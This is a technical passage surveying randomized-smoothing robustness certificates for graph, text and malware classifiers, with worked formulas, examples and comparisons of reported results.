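$$\Pr[\phi(x)_i \neq x_i] = \begin{cases} p_- & \text{if } x_i = 1,\\ p_+ & \text{if } x_i = 0. \end{cases}$$

With $p_- = 0.6$ and $p_+ = 0.01$, an abstract keeps 20 of its 50 words and gains about 28 false ones. It loses more real words than under the uniform noise but gains only a tenth as many false ones. Bojchevski and colleagues call this noise sparsity-aware.

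The attack model also limits additions and deletions separately. A certificate with radii $r_a$ and $r_d$ covers every attack that adds at most $r_a$ ones and deletes at most $r_d$ ones, anywhere in the input. For a graph, this means adding at most $r_a$ edges and deleting at most $r_d$. Certifying every pair of radii with $r_a + r_d = r$ gives a guarantee for Hamming distance $r$.

### Why the size of the graph drops out

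With $x$ again the original input and $\bar{x}$ the attacked one, the positions that the attacker left alone still cancel in the likelihood ratio, because equal values receive equal noise. Each changed position contributes one of four factors:

| Attacker's change | Noisy copy has the original value | Noisy copy has the attacker's value |
|---|---|---|
| Addition (0 to 1) | $(1-p_+)/p_-$ | $p_+/(1-p_-)$ |
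| Deletion (1 to 0) | $(1-p_-)/p_+$ | $p_-/(1-p_+)$ |

Going from the middle column to the right-hand one multiplies the ratio by

$$c = \frac{p_+\,p_-}{(1-p_+)(1-p_-)}$$

in both rows. So it makes no difference which of the changed positions the noise has flipped, only how many. If $q$ counts them, the likelihood ratio is

$$\eta_q = c^{\,q}\left(\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}\right)^{r_a}\left(\frac{1-p_-}{p_+}\right)^{r_d}.$$

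As $q$ runs from 0 to $r_a + r_d$, there are $r_a + r_d + 1$ regions, whatever the size of the input. They also come already sorted, because the ratio falls steadily with $q$ as long as $p_+ + p_- < 1$. (If the two probabilities add up to exactly 1, a noisy position is 1 with probability $p_+$ whatever it was before. Every majority is then certified for every attack, but the classifier sees pure noise.)

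The original algorithm of Lee and colleagues sorted the noisy copies by their distances from $x$ and from $\bar{x}$, which gives up to $(d+1)^2$ regions for an input with $d$ positions. The citation graph has 3.9 million pairs of papers, so this could mean 16 trillion regions. The new method needs six regions for an attack with five changes.

The greedy solution also needs the probability of each region. Under noise from $x$, each of the $r_a$ added positions flips with probability $p_+$ and each of the $r_d$ deleted ones with probability $p_-$, all independently. The number of successes in independent trials with unequal probabilities has a Poisson-binomial distribution, so

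$$\Pr[\phi(x) \in R_q] = \Pr[Q = q], \qquad Q \sim \mathrm{PB}(\underbrace{p_+,\dots,p_+}_{r_a},\underbrace{p_-,\dots,p_-}_{r_d}).$$

Under noise from $\bar{x}$, a sample falls in the same region when $q$ positions keep the attacker's value, so the trials have success probabilities $1-p_-$ and $1-p_+$ instead. A short recursion computes both distributions.

For one addition and one deletion at $p_+ = 0.01$ and $p_- = 0.6$, the three regions are:

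| Flipped positions $q$ | Probability from $x$ | Probability from $\bar{x}$ | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.396 | 0.006 | 66 |
| 1 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.396 | 1/66 |

The worst classifier fills the first row and then part of the second. Its vote share after the attack is $0.006 + (p - 0.396)$, which exceeds one half when $p$ is above 0.89.

On ImageNet, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are equal and each position has 256 values, this method gives the same certificates as Lee and colleagues in 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days. Neither time includes collecting the votes. An earlier shortcut based on f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, took 28 milliseconds but gave weaker guarantees. It certified 36% of the photographs at radius 1 and none at radius 7, compared with 54% and 18% for this method.

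The same approach covers an attacker who changes both the citations and the words. Each part gets its own noise and its own pair of radii, and the likelihood ratio of a noisy copy is the product of the two parts' ratios, much as in the later hybrid certificate for text and images. The numbers of regions also multiply, so five additions and five deletions in each part give $11 \times 11 = 121$ regions. Each further part with its own radii multiplies the number again.

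### Noise that only deletes

The calculation becomes very simple when $p_+ = 0$, so that the noise deletes edges and never adds any. Suppose the attacker deletes $r_d$ edges. If at least one of them survives the noise from $x$, the noisy copy could not have come from $\bar{x}$, and the worst classifier puts as many of its correct votes there as it can. This happens with probability $1 - p_-^{r_d}$. Otherwise the noise has removed all of those edges itself, and the copy is just as it would be if the attacker had removed them. The vote share after the attack is therefore at least

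$$\rho(p) = \frac{p - (1 - p_-^{r_d})}{p_-^{r_d}},$$

which is above one half when

$$p > 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_-^{r_d}.$$

With $p_- = 0.8$, certifying robustness to three deletions requires a vote share above 0.744. The threshold rises to 0.836 for five deletions, 0.946 for ten and 0.994 for twenty. Under uniform flips with probability 0.2, the threshold is 0.992 for only three changes.

Additions are another matter. If the attacker adds $r_a$ edges, the noise removes all of them with probability $p_-^{r_a}$. In every other case the copy contains an edge that no copy of the clean graph contains, so the votes on the clean graph give no information about it, and the worst classifier gets all such copies wrong. The bound is

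$$\rho(p) = p \cdot p_-^{r_a}.$$

With $p_- = 0.8$, certifying two additions requires a vote share of 0.781, and certifying three requires 0.977. Four additions cannot be certified even with a unanimous vote, because $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$ is below 0.5.

This one-sided noise is still useful to a defender who suspects that the observed graph contains inserted edges, because deleting those edges would recover the clean graph. Bojchevski and colleagues found that setting $p_+$ to zero considerably raised the share of nodes certified against edge deletions.

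They also improved the certificate for more than two classes. Requiring the leader to keep more than half of the vote is stricter than necessary when the rest is spread over several labels. Their multi-class version also bounds the runner-up's share from above, calculates how far the attack could raise it, and checks that the leader stays ahead. For example, suppose the leader has 0.60, the runner-up has 0.10, and the attacker can delete three edges under delete-only noise with $p_- = 0.8$. The leader can fall to $(0.60 - 0.488)/0.512 = 0.219$ and the runner-up can rise to $0.10/0.512 = 0.195$, so the prediction is safe, although 0.60 is below the 0.744 that the majority rule requires. The bounds for all the classes have to hold at once, so each gets a smaller error probability and is a little looser. In the experiments, the multi-class version certified slightly more nodes at most radii,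 but the simple majority rule did better at the largest ones.

### What the noise certifies on Cora-ML

The main comparison concerns the word vectors. Bojchevski and colleagues trained a graph convolutional network, which averages information over neighbouring nodes, and computed each paper's largest certified radius for deleted words and for added words. Averaged over the papers, the radii were:

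| Noise | Deleted words | Added words |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips, 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| $p_+ = 0.01$, $p_- = 0.6$ | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| $p_+ = 0.01$, $p_- = 0.8$ | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| $p_+ = 0$, $p_- = 0.8$ | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The uniform flips used a probability of 0.1 because the classifier became too inaccurate above that. An alternative that shows the classifier a random fifth of the positions did no better, averaging 2.01. The last row fits the calculation above, in which no paper can have a radius above three for additions.

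Heavy noise on the words reduced accuracy by at most 2% across the settings compared, and moderate noise made the network slightly more accurate. The paper likens this to dropout, a training method that hides random parts of the input or network.

Robustness was harder to certify against changed citations than against changed words, and hardest against added citations. Of the networks tested, a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, was the most robust to changed words. APPNP, which first classifies each node by its own features and then spreads the predictions along the edges, was the most robust to changed citations. According to the paper, none of the networks was very robust to changes in the graph.

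Bojchevski and colleagues also compared their certificate with two earlier white-box certificates for particular networks. Theirs was slightly better against deleted words and worse against added words. It was much better against deleted citations, on a sample of 50 nodes. But the white-box certificates apply to the ordinary network and the new one applies to its smoothed version, so the comparison reflects both the strength of the proof and the robustness of the model.

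### Why added edges are hard to certify

Part of the difficulty is that the classifiers really are vulnerable. If a paper has only six citations, a few new links to papers from another field can outweigh them and change its predicted class, and no valid certificate can cover an attack that works.

The rest comes from the noise. To certify an addition, the noise must make the attacked graph resemble a noisy version of the clean graph, either by deleting the new edge or by adding similar edges to the clean graph. Deletion is of limited use because certifying many additions this way also removes nearly all the original edges. By the formula for delete-only noise, certifying twenty additions requires a deletion probability $p_-$ above 0.966, which leaves a paper with six links about 0.2 links on average.

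The second way works much better in theory. Let $p_+ = 0.2$ and $p_- = 0.6$, and suppose the attacker adds twenty edges. Noise on the clean graph adds about 4 of those twenty edges, and noise on the attacked graph keeps about 8 of them. The two distributions overlap a good deal, so a vote share of 0.978 certifies all twenty additions. But $p_+ = 0.2$ also gives every Cora-ML paper about 560 random neighbours. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore used a $p_+$ of only 0.00002 for citations in their joint experiment, which adds about 80 links to the entire graph. With that $p_+$ and their $p_-$ of 0.4, certifying a single added edge requires a vote share of 0.99998.

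This problem does not arise with small graphs. Classifiers of whole graphs can be certified in the same way, and Bojchevski and colleagues tested this on MUTAG, a set of 188 chemical compounds labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. A molecule has few atoms, so even $p_+ = 0.2$ adds few false bonds, and a large share of the compounds were certified against both additions and deletions.

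### Using how a graph network passes messages

In every graph network, a node receives information about the rest of the graph only through messages that travel along edges, one step per layer. Black-box certificates ignore this, but *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2022) uses it. Its attacker controls whole nodes and can rewrite all of their features, but cannot change edges. On Cora-ML, an attacker who controls one node could change up to 2,879 positions, far more than any of the radii above.

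The noise deletes edges at random and hides the features of some nodes. If no message from the attacker's nodes reaches the target, the prediction cannot depend on what the attacker wrote. The vote share can therefore fall by at most $\Delta$, the probability that at least one message gets through, and the label is safe if

$$p - \Delta > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.6 and hides no features. A message from a node whose only route to the target is a single edge arrives with probability 0.4, which falls to 0.16 if the route has two edges. A vote share of 0.70 is enough to certify the target against the more distant node but not against the neighbour. The guarantee therefore improves with distance, and it covers much larger changes. However, the method requires a network that passes messages and an attacker who changes only features. The certificate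 is often called grey-box because it uses only the way messages travel through the network.

*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023), by Scholten and colleagues, deals with a different waste. If the attacker controls only a few nodes, noise on the features of every node does unnecessary damage. The method first selects each node at random with probability $s$ and then adds noise to the selected nodes only. The base classifier may see which nodes those are. If the attacker controls $r$ nodes, the noise selects all of them with probability $s^r$. When it misses any of them, the worst classifier can tell the original from the attacked input. The certificate writes off those cases and applies an ordinary certificate $\rho$ to what remains:

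$$p' = s^r \cdot \rho\!\left(\frac{p - (1 - s^r)}{s^r}\right).$$

With a vote share of 0.95, a selection probability of 0.9, and one changed bit in one node under uniform flips with probability 0.2, the bound is 0.70, compared with 0.80 if every node receives noise. The same vote share therefore gives a weaker guarantee, but a tenth of the nodes on average reach the classifier without noise, which may make its votes more consistent. Scholten and colleagues report a better balance of accuracy and robustness for both nodes and images. The outer step works with any inner noise, including the sparsity-aware kind.

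### Cleaning the noisy graph before classifying it

Neither method solves the problem of added edges. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) returns to the heavy noise that certifies against many added edges, but repairs the graph before the network classifies it. In a citation graph, the repair uses the papers' words. Papers from the same field tend to share vocabulary and cite each other, so a link between two papers with no vocabulary in common is probably noise.

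Before any sampling, the method computes a similarity score for every pair of nodes. In each noisy graph, it removes edges with low scores and adds missing edges with high scores. The two cut-offs depend on the noise level. If the noise is expected to add 700,000 edges, for example, the lower cut-off removes about that many. The simplest score is the Jaccard similarity, the number of words two papers share divided by the number that appear in either. Another version, SimAug, learns from the training graph which words matter most.

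This repair needs no new proof, because the cleaning step and the network together are just another base classifier. It does assume that the attacker doesn't change the words, because the scores are computed from them and must be the same before and after the attack.

Lai and colleagues tested the method on nodes that the network had not seen in training. Many earlier graph certificates were tested on networks trained on the whole graph, including the test nodes, so a network could look robust by memorizing the clean graph. With $p_+ = 0.2$ and $p_- = 0.6$, only 17% of the edges in a noisy Cora-ML graph linked papers from the same field, compared with 85% in the original. Cleaning with SimAug raised the share to 92%. Certified accuracy against twenty added edges rose from 14.0% to 71.2% on Cora-ML and from 14.7% to 70.9% on Citeseer, another citation graph.

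These are increases of about 400%, but the baseline had failed. On Cora-ML, which has seven classes, the uncleaned classifier scored 14.0% at every radius, as a classifier would if it gave every paper the same label. The results for deleted edges are a fairer test because the plain method works there. With $p_+ = 0$ and $p_- = 0.8$, SimAug raised the certified accuracy at twenty deletions from 48.8% to 61.4% on Cora-ML and from 58.7% to 66.2% on PubMed, a larger citation graph.

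It is also unclear how much the cleaned graph still depends on the real citations. With hundreds of false neighbours per paper, most of the information about which edges to keep must come from the words. On PubMed, the certified accuracy was 80.0% at every radius from 0 to 20 additions, which suggests that the edges hardly affected the predictions. The natural baseline for these figures is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the words, since changes to the citations cannot affect it.

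The cleaning takes almost no time. Training and certification on Cora-ML took about nine minutes with SimAug and nearly ten without it, partly because the cleaned graphs have fewer edges. SimAug also improves certificates that use no random noise. GNNCert assigns each edge to one of several smaller graphs by a fixed rule and takes a vote among them, so one changed edge affects only one vote. Each smaller graph lacks most of the original edges, and SimAug restores some of them. With twenty smaller graphs, the certified accuracy on Cora-ML at seven changed edges rose from 65.1% to 74.2%.

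### Votes that a filter discards

The second component of AuditVotes discards the network's low-confidence votes and computes the vote share from the rest. A small example shows that the ordinary certificate can be invalid for a filter that depends only on the noisy graph, although Lai and colleagues claim that it remains valid for any such filter.

Let each bit flip with probability 0.2, so that certifying a label against one changed bit requires a vote share of 0.875. Suppose the base classifier outputs "spam" if the attacked bit has its original value and "legitimate" otherwise, and a filter discards half of the "legitimate" votes based on the other bits. Before the attack, 80% of the noisy copies yield "spam" votes and 10% yield "legitimate" votes that survive the filter. The share of "spam" among the remaining votes is $0.80/0.90 = 0.889$, which is above 0.875, so the label is certified.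 After the attack, the shares of copies are 20% for "spam" and 40% for "legitimate", so the label changes.

The proof mishandles the likelihood ratio. Among the retained copies, each probability must be divided by the share of copies the filter retains. That share was 0.9 before the attack and 0.6 after it, but the proof cancels the two as if they were equal.

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, found the same error in the version of AuditVotes for images with Gaussian noise. Using the released model and a fixed set of 128 photographs, they searched for small shifts that change the filtered prediction. In twelve cases they confirmed that the label changed inside the claimed radius. Their tests do not cover graphs, but the graph proof makes the same substitution.

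They also give a correction that requires no further model runs. It keeps discarded votes in the total, so "spam" in the example has a share of 0.80 rather than 0.889 and fails the test. With the correction, the filter no longer appears to help. On CIFAR10 at a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 60.1% under the flawed calculation and 32.0% under the valid one, compared with 39.2% for the same model without a filter.

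For graphs, the error matters most for deletions, where the filter had seemed to raise certified accuracy on Cora-ML from 61.4% to 66.7%. Against twenty added edges, the filter had added just 0.1 percentage points to the 71.2% from cleaning alone, which does not depend on the faulty proof.

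## Text and program files: hiding words and deleting symbols at random

Random replacement has a drawback on text, because nothing marks which words are real. If the noise keeps a fifth of the words in a twenty-word review and replaces the rest with random vocabulary, the base classifier receives about four real words among sixteen false ones. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) hides the other words instead. Its noise, called randomized ablation, keeps the symbols at $k$ of the $d$ positions, chosen at random, and puts a special blank symbol everywhere else.

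### The chance of showing an altered word

Suppose an attacker changes $r$ of the $d$ positions. If the noise hides all of them, the original and the altered text leave the same visible words in the same places, and the base classifier gives both the same label. Only copies that show at least one altered position can change their vote. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to choose the visible positions, and $\binom{d-r}{k}$ of them avoid the altered ones. The probability of showing at least one is therefore

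$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-r}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

The vote share $p$ can fall by at most $\Delta$, so the label is safe if $p - \Delta > \tfrac{1}{2}$. This is the same condition as in the message-interception certificate for graphs, where $\Delta$ was the probability that an attacker's message gets through. The condition does not depend on the size of the vocabulary or on which words the attacker chooses. No better bound exists for an unknown classifier, since such a classifier might be right whenever the input shows the original word at an altered position and wrong whenever it shows the attacker's word there.

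If a sentence has $d = 20$ words and $k = 4$ of them are visible, a single altered word is visible with probability $4/20 = 0.2$. If two words are altered, both are hidden with probability $(16 \times 15)/(20 \times 19) = 0.632$, so at least one is visible with probability 0.368.

| Changed words | Chance that at least one is visible | Vote share required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.868 |
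| 3 | 0.509 | 1.009 |

With three changed words, more than half of the copies show an altered word, so even a unanimous vote is not enough for a certificate. Showing only two words per copy would allow certificates for up to five changes, but the classifier would have to judge the sentence from those words alone.

Hiding words instead of replacing them at random barely changes the vote share required for the proof. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, random replacement that keeps each word with probability 0.2 also needs a vote share of about 0.70 to certify one change. Hiding helps by making the base classifier's task easier. Levine and Feizi compared the two kinds of noise on ImageNet-sized pictures at settings where both need a vote share of 0.596 for one change. If all pixel values are equally likely, the copy with hidden values carries about 116,000 bits about the original, compared with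 about 51,000 for the copy with random values.

On MNIST digits, a network given 45 of the 784 pixels classified 96.7% of the images correctly, with a median certified radius of 8 pixels. Lee and colleagues' random replacement gave a median of 4. On ImageNet, the medians were 16 for hiding pixels and 1 for random replacement. The real difference is larger, because Levine and Feizi count a pixel as one change even if all three of its colour values change. With 100 visible pixels, the MNIST network's accuracy rose to 98.75%, but its median certified radius fell to 4.

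Levine and Feizi also attacked the network with a search method that uses only its outputs. On 275 digits, the attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed. The true median robustness therefore lies between the certified 8 pixels and the 31 that this attack needed.

### Masked words and random synonyms

RanMASK (2023), by Zeng and colleagues, applies this kind of noise to text by masking a fixed fraction of the words. The attacker may replace a limited number of words with any others, but may not insert or remove words. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues tested it in *AdaptDel* (2025) with 90% of the words masked, using the pre-trained language model RoBERTa as the base classifier. On SpamAssassin, a collection of emails, it classified 97.7% of the messages correctly and certified robustness to 5.09 changed words on average. This is close to the maximum radius of six at this masking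 rate, because if seven words were altered, at least one would be visible in more than half of the masked copies.

The same method did much worse on Yelp reviews, which the classifier sorts into five ratings. Accuracy fell from 69.3% without noise to 57.2%, and the average radius was only 0.61 words. Reviews average 134 words, compared with 228 for the emails, and a tenth of a short review often contains too little to tell four stars from five.

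A certificate against arbitrary replacements may not always be desirable. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) point out in *RS-Del* that a single replacement can reverse the meaning of a sentence. "The film was not good" and "The film was very good" differ in one word, so a classifier that labels the first sentence correctly, with a certificate for one replacement, must get the second one wrong.

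SAFER (2020), by Ye, Gong and Liu, avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker can replace words only with synonyms. Its noise also replaces words with random synonyms, so the noisy copies remain fairly readable. Suppose the noise picks each word from a list of ten synonyms, and the attacker swaps a word for one whose list shares nine of those ten. Nine tenths of the noisy copies are then equally likely before and after the swap, so the vote share can fall by at most 0.1. However, the guarantee doesn't cover a misspelling or slang term that the lists leave out, whereas RanMASK's covers any replacement.

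### When every later symbol moves

None of these certificates helps if the attacker inserts a word, because they all compare the original and altered texts position by position. A single insertion at the start of a message moves every later word one place, so nearly all positions may differ. This limitation matters for malware detectors that read a program as a sequence of bytes, since attackers often hide malicious programs by inserting code or data.

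RS-Del, the method of Huang, Marchant and colleagues, certifies against insertions, deletions and substitutions together. It deletes each symbol independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$ and closes the gaps. The noise can use deletion alone because it doesn't need to imitate the attack, only to make the noisy copies of the original and altered sequences resemble each other. Deletion does this by reducing both sequences to pieces of what they have in common.

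Suppose an attacker changes "the film was good" to "the film was not bad". The longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of words that both sentences contain in the same order, is "the film was". If the noise deletes "good" from the first sentence, or "not" and "bad" from the second, what remains is a random part of "the film was", with the same distribution in both cases.

In general, let the original have $a$ symbols outside the common subsequence and the altered sequence $b$. The noise deletes all $a$ symbols from the original with probability $p_{\text{del}}^a$. Even if every other copy voted for the predicted label, the copies without these $a$ symbols must still contribute at least $p - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^a)$ to the vote share $p$. Dividing by $p_{\text{del}}^a$ gives the label's share among those copies. The noise reduces the altered sequence to the same kind of copy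 with probability $p_{\text{del}}^b$, so the vote share after the attack is at least

$$p_{\text{del}}^{\,b}\cdot\frac{p - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,a})}{p_{\text{del}}^{\,a}}.$$

For the film example, with $p_{\text{del}} = 0.8$ and a vote share of 0.95, this is $0.64 \times 0.75/0.8 = 0.60$, so the label is safe against this change.

Pure insertions have $a = 0$ and pure deletions have $b = 0$, which gives the same two formulas as the delete-only noise on graph edges. A substitution counts as a deletion and an insertion, so $r$ substitutions have $a = b = r$. Huang and colleagues prove that this is the worst way to spend $r$ edits. The certificate for edit distance is therefore

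$$p - 1 + p_{\text{del}}^{\,r} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r \le \frac{\log(\tfrac{3}{2} - p)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}.$$

(The paper also lists radii for attackers who can only insert or only delete. Its formulas count the edits that turn the altered sequence back into the original, so from the attacker's side the two entries change places.)

The likelihood ratios needed for the greedy calculation are very hard to compute here, because the same copy can arise in many ways. For example, deleting any one letter from "aaa" leaves "aa", so the probability of "aa" is a sum over three deletion patterns, and the number of patterns grows very quickly with sequence length. RS-Del's proof instead counts only the patterns that leave part of one chosen common subsequence and ignores any other votes for the label after the attack. The resulting certificate is valid but not tight, so it understates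 the true guarantee even when the classifier is treated as unknown.

### Malware as a sequence of bytes

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del with MalConv, a convolutional network that reads the raw bytes of a program file and labels it malicious or benign. They trained it on files with randomly deleted bytes. Their main dataset, Sleipnir2, contains Windows programs, about 13,900 of them in the test set. The last column below gives the largest radius the formula allows, for a vote share of exactly 1, and is not from the paper.

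| Deletion probability | Accuracy without attack | Median certified radius (bytes) | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

For a deletion probability of 99%, for example, $\log 0.5 / \log 0.99 = 68.97$, which rounds down to the reported median of 68. The one-byte shortfall at 99.5% probably occurs because the sampling bound is always below 1. A bound of 0.9992 is enough to lower the radius to 137.

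The medians are so close to the maximum that at least half of the files must have had almost unanimous votes. Remarkably, a network can recognize malware from one byte in 200. The second dataset, VTFeed, which consists of programs that people submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal in 2020, was harder. Accuracy fell from 98.9% without noise to 86.9% at a deletion probability of 99%.

On Sleipnir2, RS-Del reached 91% certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes, using a few thousand predictions per file. But 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file in the dataset. Huang and colleagues argue that such small changes still matter in practice, because 83% of matches by one industrial set of malware-detection rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes.

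On the same files, RS-Del had higher certified accuracy than randomized ablation at every radius when the rates of deleting and hiding were equal, even though its certificate also covers insertions and deletions. The two bounds are almost identical for substitutions, so the advantage must come mainly from the network, which classifies short files more accurately than files full of blanks. The short files are also faster to process.

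A malware detector can give up some robustness on benign files, since few attackers want a harmless program to look malicious. If the detector needs fewer than half of the votes to flag a file, an attacker has to remove more votes to evade it. Lowering the threshold in this way raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. By the formula, a radius that large corresponds to flagging a file when only about 5% of its noisy copies look malicious. A benign file can then have a radius of at most about 11 bytes.

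The guarantee covers every file within the radius, including files that no longer run or are no longer harmful. This is stronger than a defender needs, but Huang and colleagues think it is unavoidable because nobody can easily describe the set of files that behave like a given program. The guarantee covers every working disguise within 137 bytes, but many working disguises involve far more edits, and some published attacks make millions.

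The evidence on such attacks is only experimental. Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and in four of the six the resulting files were well outside the certified radius. RS-Del had the lowest attack success rate for four of the six attacks. It reduced the success rate of Disp, which had no known defence, by 20 percentage points.

Counting edits fits programs better when each machine instruction, identified by a disassembler, is treated as a single symbol. The noise then deletes whole instructions, and rewriting a long instruction counts as one edit. DRSM (2023), by Saha and colleagues, instead divides the file into fixed-size chunks and combines their predictions, which protects against changes confined to one patch of the file. Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks are not confined in this way.

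### Why one deletion rate does not fit all texts

CERT-ED (2024), by the same group, applied deletion at a fixed rate to natural-language text, and found that longer texts usually tolerate higher rates. Deleting 90% of the words leaves two words of a twenty-word review, which is hardly enough to classify it, so a review that short needs a lower rate. A thousand-word review keeps 100 words, which is more than enough, so it could take a higher rate. That would allow a larger radius than 6, the maximum at 90% whatever the text's length.

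AdaptDel sets the rate by the length of the text. In the experiments, the deletion probability for a text of $n$ words is

$$\psi(n) = \max\!\left(p_{\min},\ 1 - \frac{k}{n}\right),$$

so the noise leaves about $k$ words however long the text is, unless the minimum rate $p_{\min}$ applies. For the film reviews in the IMDB dataset, which average 231 words, $p_{\min}$ was 90% and $k$ was 23. A thousand-word review then has a deletion rate of 97.7%, and its largest possible radius rises from 6 to 29. Without the minimum, a review of 25 words would have a rate of only 8% and could not be certified against a single change. The minimum makes certificates possible for short texts, but their accuracy still suffers.

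This rule breaks the RS-Del proof, because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate. Let $\psi$ be the rate for the original and $\bar{\psi}$ the rate for the altered text. Once the noise has deleted all the words outside the common subsequence, the two texts no longer produce the remaining copies with equal probabilities. The new proof starts from the observation that the mismatch depends only on how many words survive. For a deletion pattern that leaves $i$ words of the common subsequence, the probability under the altered text divided by the probability under the original is

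$$\frac{\bar{\psi}^{\,|\bar{x}|}}{\psi^{\,|x|}}\left(\frac{\psi(1-\bar{\psi})}{\bar{\psi}(1-\psi)}\right)^{i},$$

where $|x|$ and $|\bar{x}|$ are the lengths of the two texts. The proof can therefore sort the patterns by $i$ and use the greedy method again. Because it deals with whole patterns, the calculation has to round slightly, always in the safe direction.

For example, a text of 100 words with $k = 10$ and a vote share of 0.80 has a deletion rate of 0.90. If the attacker inserts one word, the rate rises to 0.901, and copies with many surviving words become slightly rarer. The worst-case classifier is right on exactly those copies. Its vote share after the attack is 0.713, compared with 0.720 if the rate had stayed at 0.90. The change in rate lowers the vote share by less than one percentage point because one insertion barely changes the length.

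To certify a radius, the algorithm has to account for every text the attacker could produce. When the deletion rate depends only on length, the bound depends only on the lengths of the original text, the altered text and their common subsequence. The algorithm therefore only has to try each way of dividing $r$ edits among insertions, deletions and substitutions, and ten edits give 66 combinations. It increases $r$ until the leading label might lose to the runner-up. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues also prove a bound for rates that depend on the words themselves, but using it requires checking every possible altered text.

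A second version, AdaptDel+, replaces the single $k$ with a separate value for each range of lengths. For each range, it searches on training texts for the $k$ that gives the largest radius while keeping certified accuracy above a chosen minimum (40% for Yelp and 75% for the other datasets). The search took 8 to 12 hours per dataset on an A100 processor. The proof still applies because the rate remains a function of length.

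### What the adaptive rate gained

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets with the same RoBERTa model. LUN is a collection of news articles for detecting unreliable news. Each entry gives the accuracy without attack, followed by the average certified radius in words, counting misclassified texts as zero:

| Dataset | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
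| Yelp | 57.2%, 0.61 | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 86.9%, 2.33 | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.7%, 5.09 | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 97.9%, 4.83 | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

RanMASK's radii cover only substitutions, while the other three also cover insertions and deletions.

The paper reports that the radius improved by over 50% on average, but the gains varied widely. Compared with CERT-ED, AdaptDel increased the radius by 14% to 32%. AdaptDel+ more than doubled it on SpamAssassin and LUN but increased it by only 3% on Yelp. On LUN, AdaptDel+ was also three points less accurate than CERT-ED.

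Some of the large gains probably have little to do with adapting to length. CERT-ED used a fixed deletion rate of 90%, which limits every radius to 6, and its results on SpamAssassin and LUN were already close to that limit. A fixed rate of 95% would have allowed radii up to 13. AdaptDel+ could use higher rates, so comparing it with CERT-ED mixes the benefit of deleting more with the benefit of varying the rate. AdaptDel is the fairer test, since its rate matches CERT-ED's for a text of average length. Its gains were smaller but appeared on all four datasets. On Yelp they came mostly from the longest quarter of the reviews, as one would expect from the argument for adaptive rates.

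The paper also claims that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This is correct, but each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by more than a million, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only about five more edits.

Deletion has a clearer advantage in speed. With 5,000 noisy copies per text, AdaptDel+ took about 2 seconds to certify a text, CERT-ED took 3 to 5 seconds and RanMASK took 9 to 15. Deletion leaves far fewer words for the language model to process, whereas masking keeps texts at their full length.

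Larger certificates did not make the classifier harder to attack in practice. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues ran five published attacks on 200 texts from each of three datasets, and AdaptDel did about as well as CERT-ED. Against TextFooler, which replaces important words with similar ones, accuracy on IMDB fell from 86.0% to 48.5% for AdaptDel and from 88.0% to 53.0% for CERT-ED. FreeLB, a defence without certificates that trains the model on adversarial examples, fell from 94.0% to 10.0%. These results do not contradict the proofs, because the attacks may change many more words than the two or three that the certificates cover on film reviews.

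### Windows programs described by features

Many malware detectors first convert a program into a fixed list of measurements instead of reading its raw bytes. These measurements include how often each byte value occurs, what the file header contains and which system libraries the program uses. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to 2,381 such features. It divides them into groups of about 50 related features, so that the noise removes related information together. In the paper's main description, each noisy copy is made by keeping 80% of the groups, setting the rest to zero, and then adding Gaussian noise to 10% of the remaining features. A LightGBM model, which combines many decision trees, classifies 50 noisy copies of each program, and the majority label is the final prediction.

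Without an attack, the smoothed detector classified 99.81% of the files correctly and the ordinary one 99.75%. With artificial noise in 40% of the feature groups, the ordinary detector's accuracy fell to 90.28%, while the smoothed one's stayed at 99.32%. In a similar experiment with MalConv, where 40% of the raw bytes were corrupted, accuracy fell to 65.54% for the ordinary network and 94.76% for the smoothed one.

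The test closest to a real attack used PyMetaEngine, which rewrites the machine code of malware without changing what the malware does. The rewriting posed hardly any threat even to the ordinary detector, which still caught 99.80% of the rewritten programs, compared with 99.86% for the smoothed one. The detectors differed greatly only when the researchers also added artificial noise to the features. At the highest noise level, the ordinary detector caught 84.14% of the programs and the smoothed one 99.60%. But this noise was random and resembled the noise that the smoothed detector had trained on. An attacker who searched for weaknesses in the smoothed detector could do much more damage.

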